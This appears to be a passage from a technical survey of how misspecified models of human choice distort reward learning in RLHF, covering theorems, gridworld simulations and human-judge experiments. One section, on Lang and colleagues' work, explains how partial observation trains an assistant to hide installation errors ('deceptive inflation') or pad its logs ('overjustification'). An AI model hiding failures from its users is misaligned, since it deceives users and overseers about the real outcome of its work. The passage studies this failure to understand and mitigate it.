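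Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount rate surprising because researchers often choose that rate somewhat arbitrarily. There may be no single correct rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so each extra step of delay matters less than the one before.

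These errors matter more when people have to guess what happens next in a clip or unfinished run of an AI agent than when they compare complete chat answers, because the reward model scores each chat answer as a whole. People judging clips may also depart from the standard model by comparing a clip with the best available play instead of adding up its rewards.

### A small error that ruins the inference

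The 2023 theorems require exactly the right best policies or ranking, and they leave open what happens when the discount rate is only slightly wrong. If small errors in the model always caused only small errors in the reward, developers could make steady progress by improving the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

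They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its assumed one, averaged over actions according to how often the person takes them. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. If annotators pick A 75% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.006. In the swayed crowd from the first section, the true values predict 38% but style raises the figure to 75%, so the divergence is 0.29.

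The discouraging result, Theorem 2, applies when actions form a continuum, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any dataset, Hong and colleagues construct a human who is as close to the model as we like but whose true reward is far from the one the program infers. The observed actions are also this human's most likely ones, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky sample.

The proof puts a narrow spike of probability at each recorded action, but only when the reward has one particular value. Suppose the assumed model spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1, but the human is a thousand times more likely than the model predicts to act within an interval one millionth wide. The spike contains only 0.1% of the probability, so the divergence is about 0.006. Yet the recorded action becomes about a thousand times more probable under that reward, and a program that uses the assumed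 model misses this evidence.

Hong and colleagues state that the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between parameters. This is too strong as a general claim. If the parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the program infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. The same construction supports a bound of about a quarter of the largest squared distance, which is still a severe error.

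They consider such a human unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a real bias that would single out exactly the actions in a dataset. A choice between two answers also cannot contain such a spike, since a single win rate describes it completely. But when one answer nearly always wins, the inferred gap in value can still be sensitive to small errors in the model of human choice. If the true values predict a 99.9% win rate but people choose the better answer only 99% of the time, the divergence is just 0.014, yet the inferred gap falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

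### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The encouraging result, Theorem 3, is an upper bound on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, $\pi^*$ is the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model. The right-hand side averages the divergence, evaluated at the true reward, over the situations the person actually encounters. Halving this average halves the upper bound on the squared error.

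The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, is a curve with a single peak that bends downwards everywhere by at least $c$. When the curve bends sharply, a poor value of the parameter fits the data much worse than the best value does.

With unlimited data, the program picks the parameter whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the real behaviour. Moving from that parameter to the true one raises the divergence by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between them, because of the dome's curvature. The increase also can't exceed the divergence at the true parameter, since a divergence is never negative. Together, these two limits give the theorem.

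This argument requires log-concavity only for the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues assume it for the real behaviour as well. The last step of their printed proof appears faulty, because it drops a term as if it were a KL divergence when it could be negative. The unlimited-data argument avoids this step.

Hong and colleagues argue that many natural biases satisfy the assumption, since making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't turn someone who already prefers chocolate towards vanilla. They also give a counterexample on a 3×3 grid, where moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of moving up therefore has two peaks as the parameter varies. This can happen whenever the same action serves two different goals.

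For the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the choice probability has a single peak or keeps rising, but it flattens as the score gap grows. For a single pair, its curvature at a gap of $g$ is $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$. The factor $2/c$ is about 10 if gaps never exceed 1, 44 if they can reach 3, and about 300 if they can reach 5. With no limit on the gaps, $c$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't apply to the weights of a neural network, because many different weights produce the same scores, so the log probability is flat in some directions.

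The bound can be informative when the model is nearly right. In the example with a predicted win rate of 70% and a real one of 75%, the squared error in the gap is 0.06, and the bound is 0.27 if gaps can reach 3. For the swayed crowd, the squared error is 2.6 and the bound is nearly 13. The theorem holds in both cases, but the second bound is too large to be reassuring, and the order inferred from the swayed crowd is wrong. A better model would help there only if developers could find out how much style sways people.

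Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by false beliefs about dynamics and by short-sightedness. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the bias, so a small enough bias does little harm. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because they require an exact match and allow a much wider range of rewards, while Hong and colleagues assume the data determine a unique parameter. But the bounds can be extremely loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, the bound for false beliefs about dynamics is 75,000 times the error in the believed probabilities.

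### The gridworld and Lunar Lander experiments

Because the bounds are so loose, the experiments are more informative about ordinary biases. Hong and colleagues first simulated a traveller on three 8-by-4 grids. The traveller received a reward of 3 for reaching the goal, 1 for stopping at a nearer waypoint, and 0 for falling into lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The program was given everything except the value of the goal, which it inferred from the traveller's movements.

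In one set of tests, the traveller underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the distant goal too readily. In another, the traveller was short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. As Hong and colleagues increased each bias, both the divergence and the reward error grew, and small divergences came with small reward errors. On one grid, both rose especially fast as the belief about slipping got worse. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

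They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways or had not finished learning the game. The same pattern appeared with both kinds of player.

For the final test, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a simplified version and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A program that assumes skilled play can easily mistake such a crash site for the intended target. As the researchers mixed more of the imitator's behaviour into the assumed model, the inferred target position became more accurate.

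This is good evidence that ordinary human clumsiness doesn't produce the sudden failures described in Theorem 2. It is weaker evidence that developers can fix their models of human choice, because the assumed model moved directly towards the behaviour that had generated the data, a target that developers of a reward model don't have. Each experiment also inferred only one number, while a reward model has to score answers to a huge range of requests. Simulations with planted biases can test richer rewards, but only for biases that researchers thought to include.

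### Annotators who see less than the system

In the poker and travel examples, the person's beliefs affected what an observer could infer. The same problem arises when annotators judge an AI agent without seeing everything it did. An assistant may read web pages or run commands in the background while the annotator sees only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF learns in such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the reward model lacks information the annotators have.

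Lang and colleagues assume that the annotator sees part of a run, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule according to the expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the choice as a judgment of the run itself. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always produces the same visible record, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the annotator (Proposition 4.1), because more data only improves the estimate of how good each run looks.

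Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The following values are invented. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failure with a visible error is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −1.5, because the user discovers it later. When the log shows no error, the annotator is 90% sure that the installation worked, so a silent log looks worth

$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-1.5) = 0.75.$$

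At β = 1, the annotator prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 85% of the time, although the hidden failure is worse. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant's work appears better than it is.

A silent success also looks worth only 0.75, less than its true value. Suppose the assistant can prove its success with a long log, but the time spent reading it reduces the run's value to the user by 0.1. The annotator then values the run at 0.9, so training favours the long log even though the user would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that, when the visible record is deterministic, any policy that looks best to the annotator but falls short of the true optimum must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

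If half of all installations fail, an assistant that does both looks worth 0.825 on average but is worth −0.3. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines the evaluation error as this difference, here 1.125. An assistant that reported failures openly and succeeded quietly would be worth 0 on average.

The gap would disappear if annotators knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, because they would then know that a silent log always means a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule is false in practice, but expect real errors to be at least as harmful as those in their analysis.

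Developers could instead try to account for what annotators believe. In the example, a developer who knows about the 90% belief still learns from the silent log only that 0.9 times the value of a silent success plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure equals 0.75. Values of 1 and −1.5 satisfy this equation, but so do 0.75 and 0.75, which would make hiding errors harmless. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in some environments but allows arbitrarily large losses in others. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls a model of the annotator's beliefs complete when no ambiguity remains.

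### When the program's own beliefs are wrong

Mistaken beliefs can also come from the program that learns the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a setting in which the program can't directly observe important facts, such as a user's intentions. It has to infer them from what it does observe, using an imperfect model of how they change. The paper assumes that the preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with correct beliefs about these facts, so the annotators are not at fault.

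Their bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks with the square root of their number. The second comes from the program's mistaken assumptions, and the third from a stabilising term they add to the analysis. More comparisons don't directly reduce the second and third parts.

A simple case shows that the error can persist, which an upper bound can't prove. Suppose an answer has value only if the user is an expert, and the annotator correctly puts the chance of that at 90%. A program that puts it at 60% will infer 1.5 times the true value, however many comparisons it receives.

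The theorem requires that errors in the inferred beliefs fade over time. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition for this can be conservative, especially when the hidden facts change almost deterministically. The constants are also very large for long runs. With ten steps and both the features and the reward parameters limited to size 1, one factor that multiplies the first two parts is about 485 million.

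The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what to improve than for predicting the size of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the belief error starts to dominate the bound when the number of comparisons reaches the inverse of that error. Beyond that point, developers gain more from inferring the hidden facts more accurately than from collecting more comparisons.

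## Simulations in which the true preference is known

To measure how large the errors in an inferred reward typically are, researchers need to know what the person really wanted. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why researchers can't make this measurement with real volunteers. People may misreport what they want, and researchers can't assign someone a single bias, because people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

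Many researchers simulate the person whose preferences are being inferred. They choose a reward, write a program that pursues it with a known bias, and record what the program does. A second program then infers the reward from this record under a standard model of human choice, such as Boltzmann rationality. Because the researchers know the true reward, they can measure the error in the inferred reward directly. They can also let an agent act on the inferred reward and measure its regret under the true one.

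### Eight biases in three simulated worlds

Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation, which a perfectly rational planner solves to find the value of each situation. The equation adds the immediate reward of the best action to the discounted value of whatever follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. By changing one part at a time, they produced eight kinds of biased planner:

| Part of the equation they changed | Resulting bias |
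|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Random errors that follow the Boltzmann formula |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Size of rewards | Prospect bias, which dulls large rewards and can give losses extra weight |
| Sum of present and future rewards | Extremal bias, which counts only the most intense moment |
| Weight on the future | Heavy discounting; a short planning horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

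They tested the planners in 20 randomly generated decision problems and on a 5-by-5 grid of ice with holes. In a driving simulator, where a car merges into traffic, they varied only the planning horizon. The main measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the program gives to the true reward after watching the planner. The random problems had 64 candidate rewards, so a program that learned nothing would score ln 64, or 4.16, and one that was certain of the true reward would score 0.

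When the program had the correct model of the bias, its results varied modestly from one bias to another. Replacing the correct model with a Boltzmann model made a much larger difference, both in the random problems and in the driving simulator, and could even make the program's estimate worse than it was before seeing any behaviour. Some of this damage may come from overconfidence instead of the wrong type of bias, because Chan and colleagues set β to 10, which makes serious mistakes very rare in the model. Log loss also has no upper limit, and a program that gives the true reward a one-in-a-million chance scores 13.8.

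A program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann model in many cases, and so did one that confused heavy discounting with a short horizon. This fits the bound of Hong and colleagues, under which a more accurate model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error.

### How a Boltzmann model misreads a short-sighted traveller

In one example, a traveller on the grid plans at most four steps ahead. The traveller heads for a nearby reward because the other reward is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann planner looks further ahead and would take this path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so that is what the program infers.

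An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the near reward is three steps away and worth 1, while the far one is six steps away and worth 4. The program is given only that each reward's value is a whole number from 0 to 4, which leaves 25 candidate pairs and a log loss of 3.22 before it observes anything. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats the whole trip as one choice.

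With β = 10 and a discount rate of 0.99, a Boltzmann traveller with these rewards would pick the near reward less than once in a trillion trips. The program therefore assigns almost no probability to the true rewards. Its average estimates are 2.8 for the near reward and 1.3 for the far one, which is the wrong order, and its log loss rises to about 30. An agent acting on these estimates collects a reward of 1 instead of 4.

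A program with the correct four-step model infers only that the near reward is above zero. This is true, and it eliminates five of the 25 candidates, which lowers the log loss to 3.00.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

A perfectly rational traveller would walk to the reward worth 4 whether the near one was worth 0 or 1, so an observer would learn nothing about the near one. The short-sighted traveller turns aside only if the near reward is worth 1, so the bias makes its behaviour depend on a value that does not affect the rational traveller's path.

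The driving simulator produced the same effect. Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four weights on keeping up speed, which a program then inferred from the driving. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four weights, and the program's log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for pure guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what it would be if the program had narrowed the four weights to two.

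Random errors can also help show how strongly people prefer an option, since people make fewer errors when more is at stake. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser picks an option worth 1 over a worthless one 73% of the time, and an option worth 3 over a worthless one 95% of the time. Someone who never errs would reject the worthless option every time in both cases, so those choices wouldn't show which of the other two is worth more.

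With 30 recorded actions from the random problems, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the program learned more from the biased planner than from a perfect one. But Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias for this comparison, and extreme strengths often made inference worse. They also acknowledge that a program needs a precise model of irrationality to gain from it. A developer with only a rough idea of how annotators err shouldn't expect this benefit.

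### Fitting β instead of fixing it

An easier option is to keep the Boltzmann model and measure its one adjustable number, β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles where each colour had its own reward. A simulated person first pursued four rewards given to the program, providing five pieces of feedback on each, and the researchers chose the β that best explained this feedback. The program then used this β and five new pieces of feedback to infer a reward it had not been given. The feedback consisted of demonstrated routes, comparisons between routes, or decisions about when to stop a robot.

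When the person followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. Fixing β at 1 did clearly worse if the person was noisier than that. Setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low, because a program with too high a β nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. If someone picks an option that is 0.5 worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-0.5\beta}$, which is 61% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 10.

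Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β doesn't change the ranking, but they assumed unlimited data and let the reward take any scale. Ghosal and colleagues used five observations and fixed the reward's scale, so the program couldn't offset a wrong β by scaling its estimates up or down. With so little data, β also determines how far each observation moves the program from its starting estimates.

They then simulated biases that no value of β describes exactly. Their regret scale runs from 0 for an agent with the true reward to 1 for one that does no better than acting at random. When the simulated person was both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, learning from demonstrations gave a regret of 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the exact model of the biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

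Fitting β didn't help with optimism, the belief that good outcomes are more likely than they are. The best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. Under extreme optimism or pessimism, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour about equally badly with every candidate reward, so the data couldn't identify the true one. Severe short-sightedness caused the same ambiguity even though the model fitted the behaviour well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the inferred reward is correct.

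Optimism matters less for comparisons between finished routes, which require no prediction. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven volunteers. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations the volunteers gave using deliberately slippery controls, but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The bigger limitation for a chat assistant is that no positive β can reverse a score gap, so fitting β wouldn't correct the ranking inferred from the swayed crowd.

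### Mistakes about which options the person had

A program can also misjudge which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

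Freedman and colleagues simulated mistakes about the set of options a person was choosing from, using four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and 24 random cases of each kind of mistake. They measured regret against an agent that used the correct set, so regret could be negative if a mistake happened to help.

| Was the best option open to the person? | Options the program assumed | Mean regret | Highest regret |
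|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the real ones, plus others | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | All of the real ones, plus others | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Some of the real ones, plus others | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every row. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases of very high regret, in which the person's choice was the worst option on the program's list. Suppose someone who dislikes lava must cross either five or six squares of it, and chooses five. If the program wrongly assumes that the alternatives were to cross two squares or to cross none, the choice looks like a preference for lava.

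At β = 1, and with lava worth either +1 or −1 per square, the program gives odds of about 160 to 1 that this person likes lava. With the correct pair of routes, it would give odds of 2.7 to 1 that the person dislikes it. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options to reduce the risk of this kind of error. In the example, adding the six-square route lowers the odds that the person likes lava to 45 to 1, so the program still reaches the wrong conclusion.

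They also proved that some mistakes cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options and each mistake is as likely as its reverse. Every harmful mistake then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount. Real mistakes need not be balanced in this way. When the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal and the program didn't know this, the regret was 0.67.

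This problem is less likely when annotators compare written answers, because the data include both options. It can still arise if an annotator skims a long answer and misses its best part. Developers who infer preferences from people's edits, or from answers people write themselves, have to guess which alternatives the writer considered.

### Planted biases in language-model data

Because the gridworld studies are small and reward models score text, newer simulations plant biases in preference data for language models. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used test questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy. The larger of their two question sets covers 29 biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with the answer the bias would produce, and usually labelled the biased answer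 as preferred in three comparisons out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

Before training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it did so less than 2% of the time. Training to maximise the score almost eliminated the correct answer, even though a quarter of the labels were correct.

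Their remedy sets a separate β for each comparison. A second language model estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and a higher estimate gives that comparison a lower β. This recovered much of the accuracy:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with β set per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
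| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

For a single pair, when biased labels outnumber correct ones, the correct answer gets the higher score only if the correct labels have a large enough β to compensate. With three biased labels for each correct one, the β of the correct labels must be more than three times that of the biased labels.

The extra information comes from the judging model. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the bias types that the judge got backwards. In effect, the judge supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said behaviour alone can't provide. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model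 overrule people's choices risks paternalism.

The main point of the older pattern holds here. A Boltzmann model can't account for an error that pushes in one direction, but even an imperfect guess about where the error occurs helps a lot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that neural networks often tolerate random label errors but learn directional ones. In its example, a bias that moves a win rate from 50% to 53% creates a score gap of only 0.12, but at τ = 0.1 that gap more than triples the assistant's odds of giving the favoured answer. Horter and colleagues didn't test whether a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about preferences than perfect choice does.

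### Simulated populations that disagree

Lasting disagreement did less damage in a simulation that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) ran for *The Sign Estimator*. They used 200 personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, and asked a language model how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another. The 43,834 pairs of answers came from a public dataset on helpfulness. They estimated each persona's utilities from these probabilities and treated the average across personas as the true preference.

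The standard Bradley-Terry fit ranked about 12% of the pairs differently from the true average. The direction of the fitted utility vector was much less accurate, at 63° from the true one. That angle would reverse 35% of pairs if answers varied equally in every direction, so much of the error is probably in features on which these answers barely differ. Training could still expose this error by pushing an assistant towards answers unlike those in the data.

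Aouad and colleagues trace the error to how the fit weights people. If the differences between answers are normally distributed, each person's weight is proportional to the average variance of their choices. Someone who prefers an answer by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, with a variance of 0.197. Someone who prefers it by 4 units picks it 98% of the time, with a variance of 0.018, so each unit of the stronger preference gets about one eleventh of the weight.

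Their alternative counts only whether the scores predict each choice correctly, regardless of confidence, and it cut the disagreement to 8%. The supporting theorem requires utilities to be spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1, 30% value it at −4, and the alternative is worth 0. The option's average value is −0.5, but with Bradley-Terry errors it wins 51.7% of comparisons, and both methods score it higher than the alternative. The test was also fairly mild, because two personas' probabilities of preferring an answer differed by only 10 percentage points on average.

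Minorities aren't always served worse than the majority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulated minorities of 1% and 10% that weighed helpfulness and harmlessness differently from the majority. The minority's average score was positive and the majority's was negative, but the groups used different scoring formulas, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

### How realistic the simulated annotators are

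Horter and colleagues chose the three-to-one ratio of biased labels, and the damage depends heavily on it. Similarly, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) divides 60 simulated raters equally into three groups, who like concise, detailed or technical answers, and makes each group 80% to 85% consistent. Real annotators may be nothing like those in either simulation.

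Simulated annotators can also make fewer errors than intended. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes its random noise as realistic and as making roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous. But with the settings it gives, the noise would reverse only about 2.5% of labels, well below the 12% to 37% error rates cited earlier for people.

Having a language model play the annotator doesn't solve this. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users shared people's preference for flattering and specific answers, but had a very different bias towards answers in particular positions. The assistants also gave simulated users more flattering and opinionated answers than they gave people.

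Simulations cannot measure how common a bias is among real annotators, because researchers choose how often the simulated annotators show it. That requires tests on people, such as the one in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which checks whether annotators notice when experimenters secretly swap their choices.

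## Experiments with human judges

Some researchers give each volunteer a goal, such as earning as much as possible with a delivery van, and ask the volunteer to compare attempts at it. Because the researchers wrote the reward, they can check which choice model best predicts the volunteer's answers.

### Judging a path by its rewards or by its regret

When annotators compare short clips of an agent, the usual choice model assumes that they add up the rewards collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

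$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that the agent could still collect from situation $s$. The Boltzmann formula stays the same, with negative regret in place of reward.

Suppose the van loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the destination. It starts ten steps away, so it can score at most 40. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination. The other shows it taking two steps away and collecting a coin worth 1. The partial returns are −2 and −1, so the standard model predicts that 73% of people prefer the detour. But after the first clip the van can still gain 42, for a total of 40, so its regret is zero. After the detour it can gain only 38, for a total of 37, so its regret is 3. The regret model therefore predicts that 95% of people prefer the first clip.

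Knox and colleagues taught a game like this to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a 10-by-10 grid and explaining the rewards in dollars. Each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people. The average loss on held-out judgments was 0.69 for coin flipping, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that the workers' actual answers were typically assigned a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model did better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

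When data were scarce, at roughly 20 to 90 judgments, the regret model produced a reward that led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With 180 or more judgments, both models always produced such a reward. The comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

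Comparisons based on partial return, the total reward in a clip, don't always identify the best policy. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between two clips of equal length, so these comparisons can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of 1. Yet a van that receives 1 per step would maximize its reward by never arriving. The comparisons can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a fixed prize of either 9 or 11. People who judge outcomes without error rank winning above not playing, and not playing above losing, for both prizes, although the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify the best policies in both cases.

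*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes partial return. The program then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats that number as a reward. If it learned these numbers exactly, the best action would still rank highest. But the comparisons don't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, and if that constant is positive and too large, the agent can collect more reward by never finishing the task.

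The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, but Knox and colleagues deliberately made this difficult in their game. The choice between the two models matters less for complete chat answers than for parts of a longer task, as do errors about the discount rate.

### Teaching people to fit the formula

Instead of changing the formula, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer. They first taught everyone the rewards of the delivery game. Then they compared groups that received some form of guidance with control groups that received none:

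| Guidance | People per group | Significant shift towards partial return? | Significant shift towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

Developers couldn't use the first kind of guidance because it requires knowing the true reward, but they could use the other three. The control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded questions asked which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making.

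Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people. The calculation may also be unnecessary, because in the new game untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the partial return model.

In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question about decision-making again produced no significant shift towards the regret model. The researchers designed a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to move people towards a third model, but it moved them significantly towards the regret model. Wording affects the answers, but researchers can't yet predict how.

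People trained to use partial return followed it more closely, but the program learned a worse reward from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

The samples are small, and the significance tests treat every judgment as independent. Ten people who each make 50 judgments don't provide 500 independent observations, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

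### What annotators believe about the agent

Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, but an annotator may doubt that the agent can achieve it. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good route only for a driver skilled enough to stay on it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the best possible behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the annotator expects from the agent.

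To test whether such beliefs affect choices, researchers recruited 259 people on the Prolific platform to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

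People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

Only 146 people passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of them to equalise the groups. They also analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. If the crash video changed which people felt confident, that could explain part of the difference.

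This kind of belief is hidden context, so a reward model can treat an annotator's distrust of the car as a preference for slow driving.

Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to examine what an annotator should believe about an agent's error rate. The agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, and at each step it had a fixed chance of acting at random. When that chance was 50%, labels from an annotator who assumed the agent was flawless led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 when the annotator assumed the true error rate. When the agent was flawless, assuming a 10% error rate cut the return from 7.92 to 3.49.

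Accurate beliefs about the agent usually helped in this simulation, but when the agent had a 10% error rate, labels that assumed it was flawless did better than labels based on its true error rate (3.11 compared with 1.47). Dandekar and colleagues suggest regularly showing annotators how the current agent behaves. This seems sensible, since annotators' earlier impressions go out of date as the agent improves during training.

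### People who repeat the same mistake

The standard choice model treats each mistake as independent, but people have habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single choices. In this model, a person adopts policy $\pi$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward, and then keeps following it. Each observed action therefore helps predict later ones.

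Suppose route B is worth 1 more to a commuter than route A, and β = 1. The standard model gives a 27% chance of A every morning, even if the commuter has taken A all week. Suppose instead that 27% of commuters settle on A and 73% on B, and that each sticks to the habit on 95% of days. An observer who sees a commuter take A once should then expect an 84% chance of A the next day.

This also changes what an observer should infer about values. Suppose the observer initially thinks A is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than B. After the commuter takes A four times in a row, the odds that A is worth more are 55 to 1 if each trip was an independent choice, but only 2.7 to 1 if the commuter chose once and then followed habit.

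Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model predicted a player's next move no better than random guessing. Their model did nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, but it needed only the rules and the reward. It adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

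This is strong evidence that errors in Overcooked aren't independent. It is only indirect evidence about reward learning, because the model was given the true reward, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring unknown rewards to future work. Their approach also can't distinguish a bad habit from a genuine preference. It only gives repeated choices less weight, which requires information about which choices came from the same person. A standard reward model doesn't have that information.

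### Choices swapped in secret

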